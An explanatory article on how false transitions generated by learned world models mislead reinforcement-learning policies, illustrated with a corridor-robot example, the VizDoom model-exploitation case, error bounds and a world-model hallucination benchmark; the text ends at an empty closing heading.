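# False data from learned environment models and its effect on the policies trained on it

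## How a learned environment model trains a policy, and how its errors get in

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from rewards. Each action changes the program's environment and earns a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Over many trials, the program shifts toward the actions that earn more. Real trials can be slow, costly or dangerous, so researchers often fit a model of the environment, called a world model, to recorded experience and let the program practise inside it. They call this practice training in imagination.

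The idea goes back at least to Richard Sutton's Dyna system of 1990, which learned partly from real steps and partly from steps generated by a learned model. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the world model in Dreamer 4 (2025) learned from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play, and the policy first copied human players, then improved using only experience generated by the world model.

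A learned model never copies the real environment perfectly, and some of the experience it generates could not have happened there. A policy trained only in the model gets no real experience to correct these errors. The harm depends on where the false experience occurs and how the training method uses it. A toy example shows both.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot is on a row of ten floor tiles, numbered 0 to 9. It starts on tile 0, and its charger is on tile 9. A closed door separates tiles 6 and 7, and pressing a button on tile 3 opens it permanently. The robot can move forward, move back or press.

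The state is everything that affects what happens next, which here is the robot's tile and whether the door is open. The reward is 10 for reaching the charger and 0 for anything else. A transition is one step of experience, consisting of the state, action, reward and next state. For example, the robot is on tile 6 with the door closed, moves forward, gets a reward of 0, and is still on tile 6 with the door closed. The policy is the rule or network that chooses the action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per step, the correct trip (three moves, a press, six more moves) has a return of 10 × 0.9⁹, or 3.87. The value of a state is the policy's expected return from that state.

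A world model takes the current state and an action and generates the next state, and often the reward. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a probability distribution, $p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward, $o$ an observation such as a camera image, and $\theta$ the parameters that training adjusts. The corridor robot sees its whole state, so its model doesn't need a separate observation.

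### The training loop

Murphy gives a general algorithm for this kind of learning. For the corridor it runs as follows.

1. Log real data. The robot wanders about, and a buffer stores its transitions.
2. Fit the model. Training adjusts θ until the logged next states and rewards are as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over the log.
3. Generate rollouts. The program draws a starting state from the log, the policy picks an action, the model generates the next state and reward, the policy acts on that generated state, and so on for a fixed number of steps. The result is an imagined rollout.
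4. Update the policy on the imagined rollouts.
5. Deploy it. The new policy runs in the real corridor, and in many systems its transitions go into the buffer and the loop starts again.

Offline methods go through the loop once, so the policy runs in the real corridor only at the end. Other methods mix real transitions into step 4, as Dyna did.

Step 2 weights each situation by how often it appears in the log, but the rollouts in step 3 go wherever the current policy takes them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) makes this point about video models: the generated data follows the policy, and errors compound along the trajectories the policy chooses. Suppose the log holds 10,000 moves, of which only 30 are pushes against the closed door. In nearly all the others, "forward" added one to the tile number. A model that has learned only that "forward"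 adds one is wrong on 0.3% of its data, but it lets the robot drive through a closed door.

### Kinds of bad data

That drive through the door is a false transition, meaning a generated transition that the real environment would not produce. It is also a rule violation, because it breaks a rule that someone could write down. Papers on generative models often use the word "hallucination" for output like this, which looks plausible but gets the dynamics wrong.

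Other false transitions break no written rule. Suppose tile 4 is freshly waxed and the real robot's wheels spin there, but in the model the robot rolls on to tile 5. The generated step looks normal, and only a comparison with the real tile would expose the error. (The arithmetic below leaves out the wax.) Other steps are obviously wrong, such as a robot on two tiles at once or an image that dissolves into a smear. These are the easiest to filter out, but how wrong a step looks is a poor guide to how much harm it does. A video of the robot gliding through the closed door could be sharp and smooth in every frame.

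If the real wheels slip on a waxed floor one time in ten and the model never generates a slip, each generated step could still really happen. The data as a whole is false because it leaves out the slips, and checking transitions individually won't reveal the error.

The model can also get the movement right and the reward wrong, for example by correctly placing the robot on tile 8 but giving it 10 points one tile early. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives a real example from a text game in which a learned model generated the game's replies. When a policy tried the command "dance" in a closet, the model generated a reply that dancing was impossible there but added ten points to the score, and the policy tried "sing" next.

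In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) treat dynamics error and reward error separately, each with its own data budget. In a small synthetic control task, reward error fell far faster than dynamics error as training data increased (the fitted exponents were 0.96 and 0.11). They attribute this to the reward being a single number while the next state consists of many, and they warn that the ratio of the exponents depends on their set-up.

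Each of these kinds differs from being outside the training data. Coverage, sometimes called support, is how well the log represents a region of states and actions. A transition can lack coverage and be true. The log may contain no instance of the robot backing from tile 8 to tile 7, but a model that has learned "back subtracts one" will still predict it correctly. The false step through the door has some coverage, because the log contains thirty examples of that state and action. A common safeguard is to fit several models and compare their predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes disagreement among such models as a warning that they may be extrapolating beyond the data. This comparison tests coverage, so five models that have all learned "forward adds one" will agree on the same false prediction at tile 7.

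### Four routes into the policy

A false transition has no effect until some procedure uses it. This commonly happens in four ways, and the closed door example can illustrate all of them.

Many methods keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning, which Dyna applies to real and generated transitions alike, moves each estimate toward a value target,

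$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

that is, the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. Tile 7 is two moves from the charger and worth 9, so the false transition sets the target for pushing at the closed door to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A real push leaves the robot where it was with a ten-move detour still ahead, and is worth 3.49. The error then travels backward, because the estimate for tile 6 is part of the target for tile 5, and so on down the corridor. On tile 3, rolling on without pressing now appears to be worth 5.90, and pressing 5.31. So the policy rolls past the button, arrives at the door and pushes at it for ever. In the model that trip is worth 4.30 from the start. Its real return is 0. The whole loss comes from one false transition that saved the robot a single move.

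Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly. REINFORCE, the simplest, raises the probability of each action in a rollout in proportion to the return that came after it. A rollout that passes through the closed door ends at the charger, so the update wrongly makes every action in it more probable, including walking past the button. Some newer methods score each rollout against the average of its group, so a false rollout can also distort the update from a correct one. If a group contains the false trip (4.30) and the correct one (3.87), the average is 4.09. The correct trip falls below that average, so the update makes pressing the button less probable. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies with a group-relative method of this kind, identifies spurious success signals late in long rollouts as the central difficulty. *HaWMPO* (2026) traces unstable policy updates to reward signals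 biased by hallucinated predictions.

Planning uses the model to choose each action. A simple planner draws many random action sequences, rolls each one out in the model, takes the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that a prediction error in planning affects the immediate choice of action, whereas in imagined training it passes through the value and policy updates. The planner's error is easy to undo, since a corrected model gives a corrected choice at the next step. But replanning alone does not correct the error. After the robot fails to push the door open, the unchanged model still predicts that the next push will work.

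The remaining way to train the policy is imitation. A program generates many rollouts, keeps those that reach the charger and trains the policy to copy them. The update doesn't use the reward, but the filter does, so a wrong reward can still affect the policy. A false success is a rollout that the model scores as a success although the same actions fail in reality. The filter keeps it, and the policy is trained to copy it.

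### Errors over many steps

Suppose that each generated step has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. A 50-step rollout then has no false steps with probability 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, so 39.5% of such rollouts contain at least one. The share is 14.0% for 15-step rollouts and 86.6% for 200-step rollouts.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification, and real errors can do less or more damage than it implies. If they cluster in a few rollouts, fewer rollouts contain one. But a false step also changes everything after it. Once the model has put the robot on the wrong side of the door, the rollout is worthless as evidence even if the model predicts every remaining move perfectly, because the real robot would not be there. Counting false steps understates this damage, since only one of the rollout's nine steps counts as false.

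In continuous settings the error can also grow, because a one-step model receives its own output as its next input. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) calls these "fake inputs" and proposes to avoid them by predicting the outcome of a whole action sequence at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a rough growth rate. If the one-step error is at most ε, the error after $H$ steps can reach the order of $\varepsilon L^H/(L-1)$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, the largest factor by which one step can widen the gap between two nearby states. With $L$ = 1.1 and 50 steps, that is about 1,170 times the one-step error. With $L$ = 0.9, gaps shrink and the total never exceeds ten times ε. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) likewise found, on simulated and real data, that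 the system's underlying dynamics affected the shape and size of the error more than any other factor. A widely used precaution is to keep rollouts short and start them from logged real states.

Timor and colleagues carry the analysis through to returns. Write $J(\pi, M)$ for the return of policy π in the real environment and $J(\pi, \hat M)$ for its return in the model. For deterministic dynamics,

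$$|J(\pi,M)-J(\pi,\hat M)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{rew}} + \frac{\gamma k L_r}{1-\gamma k L_f}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dyn}}\right), \qquad k = 1+L_\pi,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dyn}}$ are the largest one-step errors in reward and dynamics, and $L_r$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ are the Lipschitz constants of reward, policy and dynamics. The product $k L_f$ limits how much one step under the policy can widen a gap between two states, and the result needs $\gamma k L_f < 1$. Gaps may therefore grow, but more slowly than discounting shrinks later rewards: with γ at 0.9, by less than about 11% a step. The bound held in all 525 of the authors' test configurations, and it was loose, at the median about 65 times larger than the actual gap. The bigger practical trouble is that both ε terms are worst cases over every state and action, while step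 2 of the loop minimises an average over the log. The corridor model's average is excellent. Its worst case is the door.

### How selection turns random errors into bias

Timor and colleagues prove that if each reward carries fresh random noise with mean zero, REINFORCE still moves the policy in the right direction on average, and the extra variance shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. They also prove that a systematic reward error, one that depends on the state and action, biases the policy update no matter how many rollouts are used. A world model's errors are mostly systematic. The same input produces the same wrong prediction, or the same wrong distribution of predictions, so more rollouts repeat the error.

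Even if those fixed errors are too low as often as too high across different actions, choosing the action with the highest estimate creates an upward bias, because it tends to select an action whose value the model overestimates. Suppose that ten actions are all truly worth 0 and that the model's estimate of each is off by an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The estimates average 0, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. With 100 actions the highest estimate averages 2.51, and with 1,000 it averages 3.24.

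*QSIM* (2026) derives an upper bound for this case, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$ for $M$ actions and errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, which the true figure approaches as $M$ grows. The bound grows slowly with $M$, but the number of candidate sequences rises quickly with the number of moves planned. With three actions per move, a planner looking ten moves ahead chooses among 59,049 sequences. Errors also accumulate in learned values, because Q-learning takes a maximum at every step. If each new state offers ten such actions and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the apparent value of an environment whose true value is zero rises to at least 1.54/(1 − 0.9), or 15.4.

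Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment. Equal true values are close to the worst case, and the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. If one action is worth 5 and the rest 0, errors of size 1 will seldom change the choice. Smith and Winkler confirmed the shrinkage in a 2007 correction to their article, and *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) makes the same observation about value estimates in reinforcement learning.

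In the equal-value example, no choice loses any value, because every action is worth the same. A loss becomes possible if we add an eleventh action that is truly worth 1 and that the log covers so well that the model estimates its value exactly. In 82% of cases, at least one of the ten worthless actions has a higher estimate and is chosen instead, and the regret (the value lost by not taking the best action) is 1. With 100 worthless actions, the good one is almost never chosen. Selection favours actions with uncertain estimates, which are often the ones the log covers poorly.

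Careful statistics on the logged data do not remove the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends a separate evaluation sample, because choosing a policy and scoring it on the same observations creates selection bias. This is sound advice for judging a policy on real outcomes, but *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with split samples, randomised historical data and an accurate, calibrated model in which the optimised decision still has a high predicted outcome and a realised outcome of zero. Optimisation selects a decision for which the model is much less accurate than it was on its data. In the literature, "model exploitation" means that a policy has come to score well in a model by relying on such errors and does worse in reality.

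Step 5 of the loop can correct the model's errors, but only those that make an action look too good. The deployed robot pushes at the closed door repeatedly, which fills the buffer with the transitions that were scarce before, so the next fit has thousands of examples of the door staying shut. If the model had instead contained a wall that does not exist, the policy would have avoided it, and the log would never have included transitions showing that the way was clear.

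## A game agent that exploited its generated training world

The standard example of model exploitation comes from *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a shooting video game. In early runs, the policy survived by making the enemies' fireballs disappear, which no player of the real game can do. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the term "model exploitation" became established only after this work and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues.

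The game was Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooter Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs, and the player can step left, step right or stand still. The return is the number of time steps the player survives. A rollout stops at 2,100 steps, about a minute of play. The task counts as solved when the average return over 100 consecutive rollouts exceeds 750.

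### The encoder, the model and the controller

An image encoder compresses each 64 × 64 colour frame into 64 numbers. It is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a short code.

The world model is a recurrent network, so it carries a memory, called its hidden state, from one step to the next. It uses this memory, the current code and the action to predict the next code and the probability that the player dies. The prediction for the next code is a mixture of five bell curves, and the program draws a code at random from it. A mixture suits a game with abrupt alternatives, such as a monster firing or not firing, because a single bell curve would put much of its probability on something in between.

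The policy, called the controller, computes a weighted sum of the 64 numbers in the encoder's code and the 1,024 numbers in the world model's memory, then turns that sum into a move. It has one weight for each number, or 1,088 in total, compared with about 1.7 million in the world model and about 4.4 million in the encoder.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rollouts of random play, fitted the encoder and the model to them, and collected no more data. They then trained the controller inside the model with an evolution strategy. Each generation contained 64 candidate controllers, each scored by its average survival time over 16 imagined rollouts. The search needed no value estimates, so false transitions could affect the policy only by changing how long a candidate appeared to survive.

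The model reproduced a good deal of the game. The player stopped at the side walls, and several fireballs could cross the room at once on coherent paths. But the model often got the number of monsters wrong. In the initial experiments, the search found controllers whose movements kept the monsters from ever firing in some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it vanish.

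Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the agent could exploit the model. The model had learned from random play, so it was often wrong in situations that a deliberate policy reaches. The controller could also read the model's hidden state, which amounts to reading the game engine's memory instead of the screen, so the search could look for movements that changed that state in the agent's favor. Withholding the hidden state would have hurt performance, though. In the paper's car-racing task, where the policy trained on the real game, a linear controller averaged 632 points when it saw only the image code and 906 when it also saw the hidden state.

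### Sampling temperature

To remedy this, they made the model more random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how widely the program samples from the predicted distribution. A common rule raises each outcome's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the model gives a new fireball a 2% chance at some step. At τ = 1 the chance stays at 2%. At τ = 0.5 it falls to about 1 in 2,400, which averages less than one fireball per full-length rollout, and at τ = 0.1 it is practically zero. At τ = 1.15 it rises to 3.3%, and at τ = 1.3 to 4.8%.

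Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each over 100 rollouts of the real game. The ± figures give the spread across rollouts.

| Temperature τ | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
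| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

The best entry on the public leaderboard at the time was 820 ± 58.

At τ = 0.1 the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Each step in this kind of false data could really happen, but the dangerous ones are missing, like the wheel slips that the corridor model never generated. Calling the result a clever exploit is a little misleading, because when nothing attacks, a controller that dodges and one that stands still get the same score, so the search can't select for dodging. The controller's score was near-perfect in the learned model but slightly below that of random moves in the real game.

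At τ = 1, fireballs appeared and the controller learned to avoid them, but its score in the model was still 277 steps higher than in the real game. The controller could extinguish fireballs only when the model responded predictably to its movements. With more random sampling, a fireball could form anyway, and only a controller that could dodge would survive. The extra randomness made individual transitions less realistic, since fireballs wandered and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. It also made the model harder than the game, and at τ = 1.15 the policy scored higher in the real game than in training. At τ = 1.3, luck affected the outcome so much that the controller learned less, and its real score fell to 753. That policy was also more cautious, and its scores had a quarter of the spread seen at τ = 1.15.

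The difference between 868 and 1,092 is about three times its standard error across rollouts. However, the table gives only one result per temperature, so it doesn't show how much a second training run would have changed the order. The remedy also required playing the real game to find the 1.15 setting, because choosing the temperature by the imagined score would have led to 0.10, which had the worst real score.

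### Values of impossible states

Dyna and its descendants keep value estimates, which gives false data another way to affect the policy. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a model generates a state that the agent can never reach. Because real experience corrects only the values of real states, the value of an unreachable state depends entirely on how the value function started out and how it generalises. They call such a value hallucinated, and also apply the term when the agent reaches a state too rarely for its value to be meaningful. They hypothesise that moving the values of real states toward those of simulated states impedes learning.

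The corridor robot can show the mechanism. There is a wall behind tile 0, but a model that has learned "back subtracts one" predicts that backing up from there puts the robot on tile −1. Suppose the value function starts with an estimate of 6 for that tile. The target for backing up from tile 0 is then 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is higher than the 3.87 for the correct trip, so the robot reverses into the wall. The value of tile −1 is an accident of initialization, whereas the false step in the closed-door example led to a real tile with a correct value. Each real bump lowers the estimate for backing up, and each further update from the model raises it again.

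To isolate this effect, Aminmansour and colleagues built BorderWorld, a 42 × 42 grid with a reward at the centre and a border of cells that the agent cannot enter. They altered a perfect model so that its only errors were steps from real cells into the border. They also started every value at 1 to make the border look attractive.

They then compared four ways of using the model. A forward model predicts what follows a state and action, and a backward model predicts what could have come before. With either model, the value target can come from the next state or from a state several steps away. In three of the four combinations, real states can receive targets from simulated ones. The exception is a backward model with multi-step targets. It starts from a real state, generates possible predecessors, and always uses the real state's value as the target. A wrong prediction therefore mostly damages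 the value of a state the agent will never visit.

Over 250,000 steps and 30 runs, the three methods that used simulated states as targets improved briefly and then stalled. Their value estimates were high along the border, where the agents kept trying to enter cells that did not exist. The backward multi-step method kept collecting rewards, as did a simpler control that took a single backward step. This suggests that the source of the target made the difference, not the number of steps.

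BorderWorld's designers built it to trigger the failure, so it shows that hallucinated values can ruin a policy but not how often they do. Aminmansour and colleagues also ran three standard benchmarks with models learned from 100,000 samples. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the same three methods did worse than Q-learning without a model. In Cartpole, two of the three beat it. The backward multi-step method did best overall with these fixed models, but it also carries reward information back faster, which would help even if no values were hallucinated. The single-step control did well on Cartpole and Catcher but fell below plain Q-learning on Puddleworld, where fast propagation matters. The benchmark results therefore fit the hypothesis, but they don't separate the effect of avoiding hallucinated values from that of faster propagation. When the researchers let the models keep learning during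 training, the failures mostly persisted, although the gaps in Cartpole narrowed.

A difficulty specific to backward models is that the correct prediction changes as the policy improves, because what probably came before a state depends on the policy that collected the data.

Later systems have made training in imagination routine without removing these problems. Timor and colleagues point to Dreamer 3, which handles diverse control tasks with a single configuration, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber had to tune the temperature by hand for one game. They also describe model-based policy optimization (2019), which uses short rollouts from several models. The offline method MOReL, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes it, ends a rollout in an absorbing state when the models are too uncertain. Like a high temperature, this makes unfamiliar parts of the model unattractive, but it applies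 the penalty only where uncertainty is high.

### A definition by reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formal definition. Take the real environment $M$ and a model $\hat M$ with the same rewards but different dynamics. The pair is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

$$J(\pi, M) > J(\pi', M) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi', \hat M) > J(\pi, \hat M).$$

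The policy π has a higher return than π′ in reality but a lower one in the model. In the corridor, for example, π could press the button and drive to the charger, while π′ drives straight at the closed door.

| Policy | Return in the corridor | Return in the model |
|---|---|---|
| π, presses the button | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| π′, drives at the door | 0 | 4.30 |

The definition depends only on how a model ranks policies. A model that halves every return is badly wrong, but it ranks policies correctly and so isn't exploitable. The definition also leaves out some serious failures. In the VizDoom model at τ = 0.1, almost any controller would survive to the end, so the model hardly ranks controllers. A model in which every policy has the same return is "trivial" in the paper's terms, and the theorems exclude it. Training in such a model produces a useless policy even though no ranking is reversed.

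The main theorem applies when the numbers of states and actions are finite and the set of policies contains an open subset. Roughly, this means that the set includes some randomised policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. On such a set, every pair of non-trivial environments is exploitable unless the two rank all the policies identically. The theorem covers the set of all stationary policies, and it still applies when the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic ones.

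The proof compares the direction of policy change that raises the real return fastest with the direction that raises the model's return fastest. If the directions differ at some policy, a small change to that policy can raise one return and lower the other, so the two environments rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. If the directions agree throughout the open subset, they agree over the whole space, because each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and agreement between such functions on a small region extends everywhere. The two environments then rank every policy the same way.

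The paper reaches the same conclusion for non-stationary policies, which can change from one time step to the next, using an easier argument adapted from earlier work on reward hacking.

This proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find one or that doing so would reduce the real return much. Suppose that three policies have real returns of 10, 2 and 1 and model returns of 10, 1 and 2. The model reverses the order of the two bad policies, so the pair is exploitable, but an optimiser that finds the best policy in the model loses nothing. A reversal can also be tiny, because the proof uses arbitrarily small changes to a policy. A loss is likely because an optimiser favours policies whose returns the model overestimates, but this selection effect is a separate argument.

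It is still an open question which finite sets of policies are safe in general. For reward functions, earlier work had shown that under mild conditions every finite set allows a different, non-trivial reward that reverses no ranking. The 2026 paper proves by counterexample that the same conditions don't guarantee this for dynamics. Exploitation is impossible in that counterexample, however, because its three policies have the same ranking under every model. Whatever the dynamics, one earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and one falls in between.

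The paper also shows that any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking, in which a stand-in reward ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. For the corridor, the stand-in reward for each action on each tile is how often π′ takes that action there in reality minus how often π does, with later visits discounted. This reward is positive for pushing at the closed door and negative for pressing the button, so it ranks π′ first. The conversion doesn't work in reverse. If the reward depends only on the action and the policies ignore the state, changing the dynamics can't alter any return, but changing the reward can still reverse the order.

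### The simulation lemma and the safe horizon

How much can a small error cost? The classical answer is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 and which bounds the difference between a policy's value in the model and its value in reality. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest error in the expected reward, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the real and predicted next-state distributions, which is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. Then

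$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With exact rewards, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. A policy's return is at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing for a model that is 99% right everywhere.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that much of this pessimism comes from double counting. The usual proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so that after 200 steps it has misplaced 200% of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains, which is 37% after 100 steps at δ = 0.01. Summing the discounted rewards over the part that no longer overlaps gives

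$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

For the same numbers this is 100 − 1/(1 − 0.9801), or 49.75. The two bounds are close when errors are very small (9.9 and 9.0 at δ = 0.001), but the gap widens quickly as errors grow. At δ = 0.1 the classical bound is 990, far above the possible maximum, and the newer one is 90.8.

The newer bound is also the best possible, because some environments reach it exactly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts the idea to models that reverse the ranking of two policies. For example, a pump might earn 1 per step until it breaks and nothing afterwards. In reality, setting A is safe and setting B breaks the pump with probability 1% at each step, but the model has the two settings swapped. With a discount factor of 0.99, always choosing A is truly worth 100 and always choosing B is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99)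 = 50.25. A policy trained in the model therefore chooses B and loses 49.75, about half of the attainable return, because the model's breakage probability for each setting is off by one percentage point.

Small reversals may not matter in practice, so the paper also defines a weaker notion. A model is ε-exploitable if two policies exist that reality and the model rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, this can't happen as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

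$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The paper calls $H$ the safe horizon. With δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, it is 11 steps (a discount of about 0.91). Reducing the model error tenfold, to 0.001, extends it only to 32.6 steps. A simpler sufficient condition, that the effective horizon be less than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, shows why the growth is slow, since doubling the horizon requires cutting the error to about a quarter.

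"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. If the model ranks a worse policy ahead by slightly less than ε, the definition does not count that as exploitation, even when the real gap is larger than ε. Lobel and Parr show that choosing the best policy in the model loses at most twice the value error. Within the safe horizon the value error is at most ε, so the real loss is at most 2ε.

Beyond the safe horizon, some pair of environments is ε-exploitable, but a particular pair may not be. The paper gives two exploitable examples, each with three states, a discount of 0.9 and a greatest possible return of 10. In one, δ was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66. In the other, δ was only 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35. The largest transition error is by itself a poor guide to the harm. A regret certificate for one trained policy would be more informative than these worst-case guarantees.

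### Reward errors and dynamics errors

Under Lobel and Parr's formula, a reward error of 0.01 at every step with perfect dynamics gives a bound of 1 out of 100, compared with 49.75 for a transition error of 0.01. Transition errors raise the bound more because their effects carry over into later steps.

In VizDoom, the error was mainly in the dynamics. The model wrongly produced no fireballs, but the controller's long survival time was the correct score for a world without them. The text-game model made a reward error when it gave points for dancing in a closet. More accurate scoring would have fixed that error but not the VizDoom exploit.

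The distinction matters for spending, because a project can buy more transitions or more reward labels. Timor and colleagues derive the budget split that minimises their bound. Lower label prices favour buying more labels, and so do shorter horizons, because transition errors then have less time to affect the result. The formula is more reliable about which way to shift the budget than about how far. With the worst-case constants from the bound, it overstated the best ratio of transitions to labels by a median factor of nearly 2,000 on one set of control problems. On separate test problems with curved value functions, using measured sensitivities reduced the typical discrepancy to about 5%, but measuring them requires evaluating the policy under many altered models, which may be impractical at scale.

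They also compare buying a few accurate labels with buying many noisy ones. If doubling the price of a label cuts the variance of its noise by more than half, the accurate labels are the better purchase. If it cuts the variance by less than half, the noisy labels are better. This rule covers random noise, not systematic reward errors.

### When the policy leaves the data

These bounds again use worst-case errors, whereas researchers usually measure average error on held-out data, as Timor and colleagues do in their scaling experiment. That average depends on which policy collected the data. The corridor model was wrong on 0.3% of the steps in its log but on one in nine steps of the imagined trip through the door, so changing the policy raised the rate of false steps about 37-fold without any change to the model.

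Suppose the new policy never chooses an action more than $C$ times as often as the logging policy would in the same state. Any sequence of $n$ steps is then at most $C^n$ times as probable as under the logging policy, so the expected model error at step $n$ can grow by at most that factor. With $C$ = 1.1, the limit is 2.6 after 10 steps and 117 after 50. With $C$ = 2, it exceeds 1,000 after 10 steps. Low held-out error is therefore good evidence that the model is accurate for short rollouts of policies close to the logged behaviour, but weak evidence of its accuracy for longer rollouts or other policies.

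Ha and Schmidhuber trained their world model on random play, but their controller moved purposefully for up to 2,100 steps, so its behavior was far from the training data. They noted that one round of data collection was enough only because the game was simple. For harder tasks, they proposed alternating between real play and further model training. World-VLA-Loop, a later robot system described in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, does this by adding the updated policy's rollouts to the model's training data, because a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

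## Where false transitions come from: tests with known dynamics

Adding a policy's own rollouts to the training data will remove false transitions only if gaps in the data cause them. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) argues that such gaps are the main cause. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) compares models trained on identical data with two different objectives (the prediction tasks scored during training). Models trained with one objective predicted most unseen transitions correctly, while those trained with the other failed almost completely. Both studies used simulated worlds, so predictions could be checked against the true outcomes.

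### Three places where a video model can fail

Hansen and Wang built MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot arms, walking figures, mazes and Atari games. It contains 65,600 trajectories with the true actions and rewards. These come from expert policies, experts whose actions the researchers corrupted, random or idle play, and people at a keyboard (1,400 trajectories). Each task also has a live simulator, so anyone can run the actions from an imagined rollout there to see what would actually happen.

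Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter reproduction of Dreamer 4 on 200 of the tasks and held out ten for testing. The model has an encoder that compresses each frame into a code of 64 × 64 numbers, a dynamics network that predicts the next code from earlier codes and the action, and a decoder that turns a code back into a frame. They trace a different kind of failure to each stage.

Perceptual hallucination starts in the encoder and decoder. When they process a maze with an unfamiliar layout, they may put the agent and the goal in the right places but reproduce the walls of a maze from the training data. This error occurs before the model predicts anything, so every later prediction is based on the wrong walls.

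Action marginalization starts in the dynamics network, which predicts nearly the same next code whatever the action. "Marginalizing" is the statistical term for averaging a variable out. Here the network learns

$$p(z' \mid z) = \sum_a \pi_{\log}(a \mid z)\, p(z' \mid z, a),$$

where $z$ is the current code, $z'$ the next one, and $\pi_{\log}(a \mid z)$ the share of cases in which the log contains action $a$ in that situation. If the log nearly always contains the same action there, the average fits the data about as well as the correct prediction does. Suppose the corridor log came from an expert that always presses the button on tile 3. A model that predicts "the door opens" on tile 3 for every action makes no error on this log, but in its imagined rollouts the robot can open the door by driving forward. *AnyGoal* (2026) raises the same concern about Push-T, a block-pushing task in which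 a model may learn the regularities of the recorded rollouts instead of the effects of actions.

To test for this failure, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among the examples in a batch and measure how much the prediction error rises. They count the model as ignoring the action if the error rises by less than 10%.

Scene divergence develops over a multi-step rollout. In one example, a Pong ball that has left the court teleports back into play. Errors accumulate in any long rollout, but Hansen and Wang reserve the term for physically implausible events. Their measure is cruder than that definition. It compares the squared pixel error of the rollout with that of a frozen copy of the last real frame:

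$$\Delta\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{frozen}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{rollout}}}.$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures pixel accuracy in decibels. A gain of 10 decibels over the frozen frame means the rollout has a tenth of the squared error, and a gain of 0 or less counts as divergence. A Pong ball covers few pixels, so a rollout could show the ball teleporting and still beat the frozen frame.

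### The warning signals

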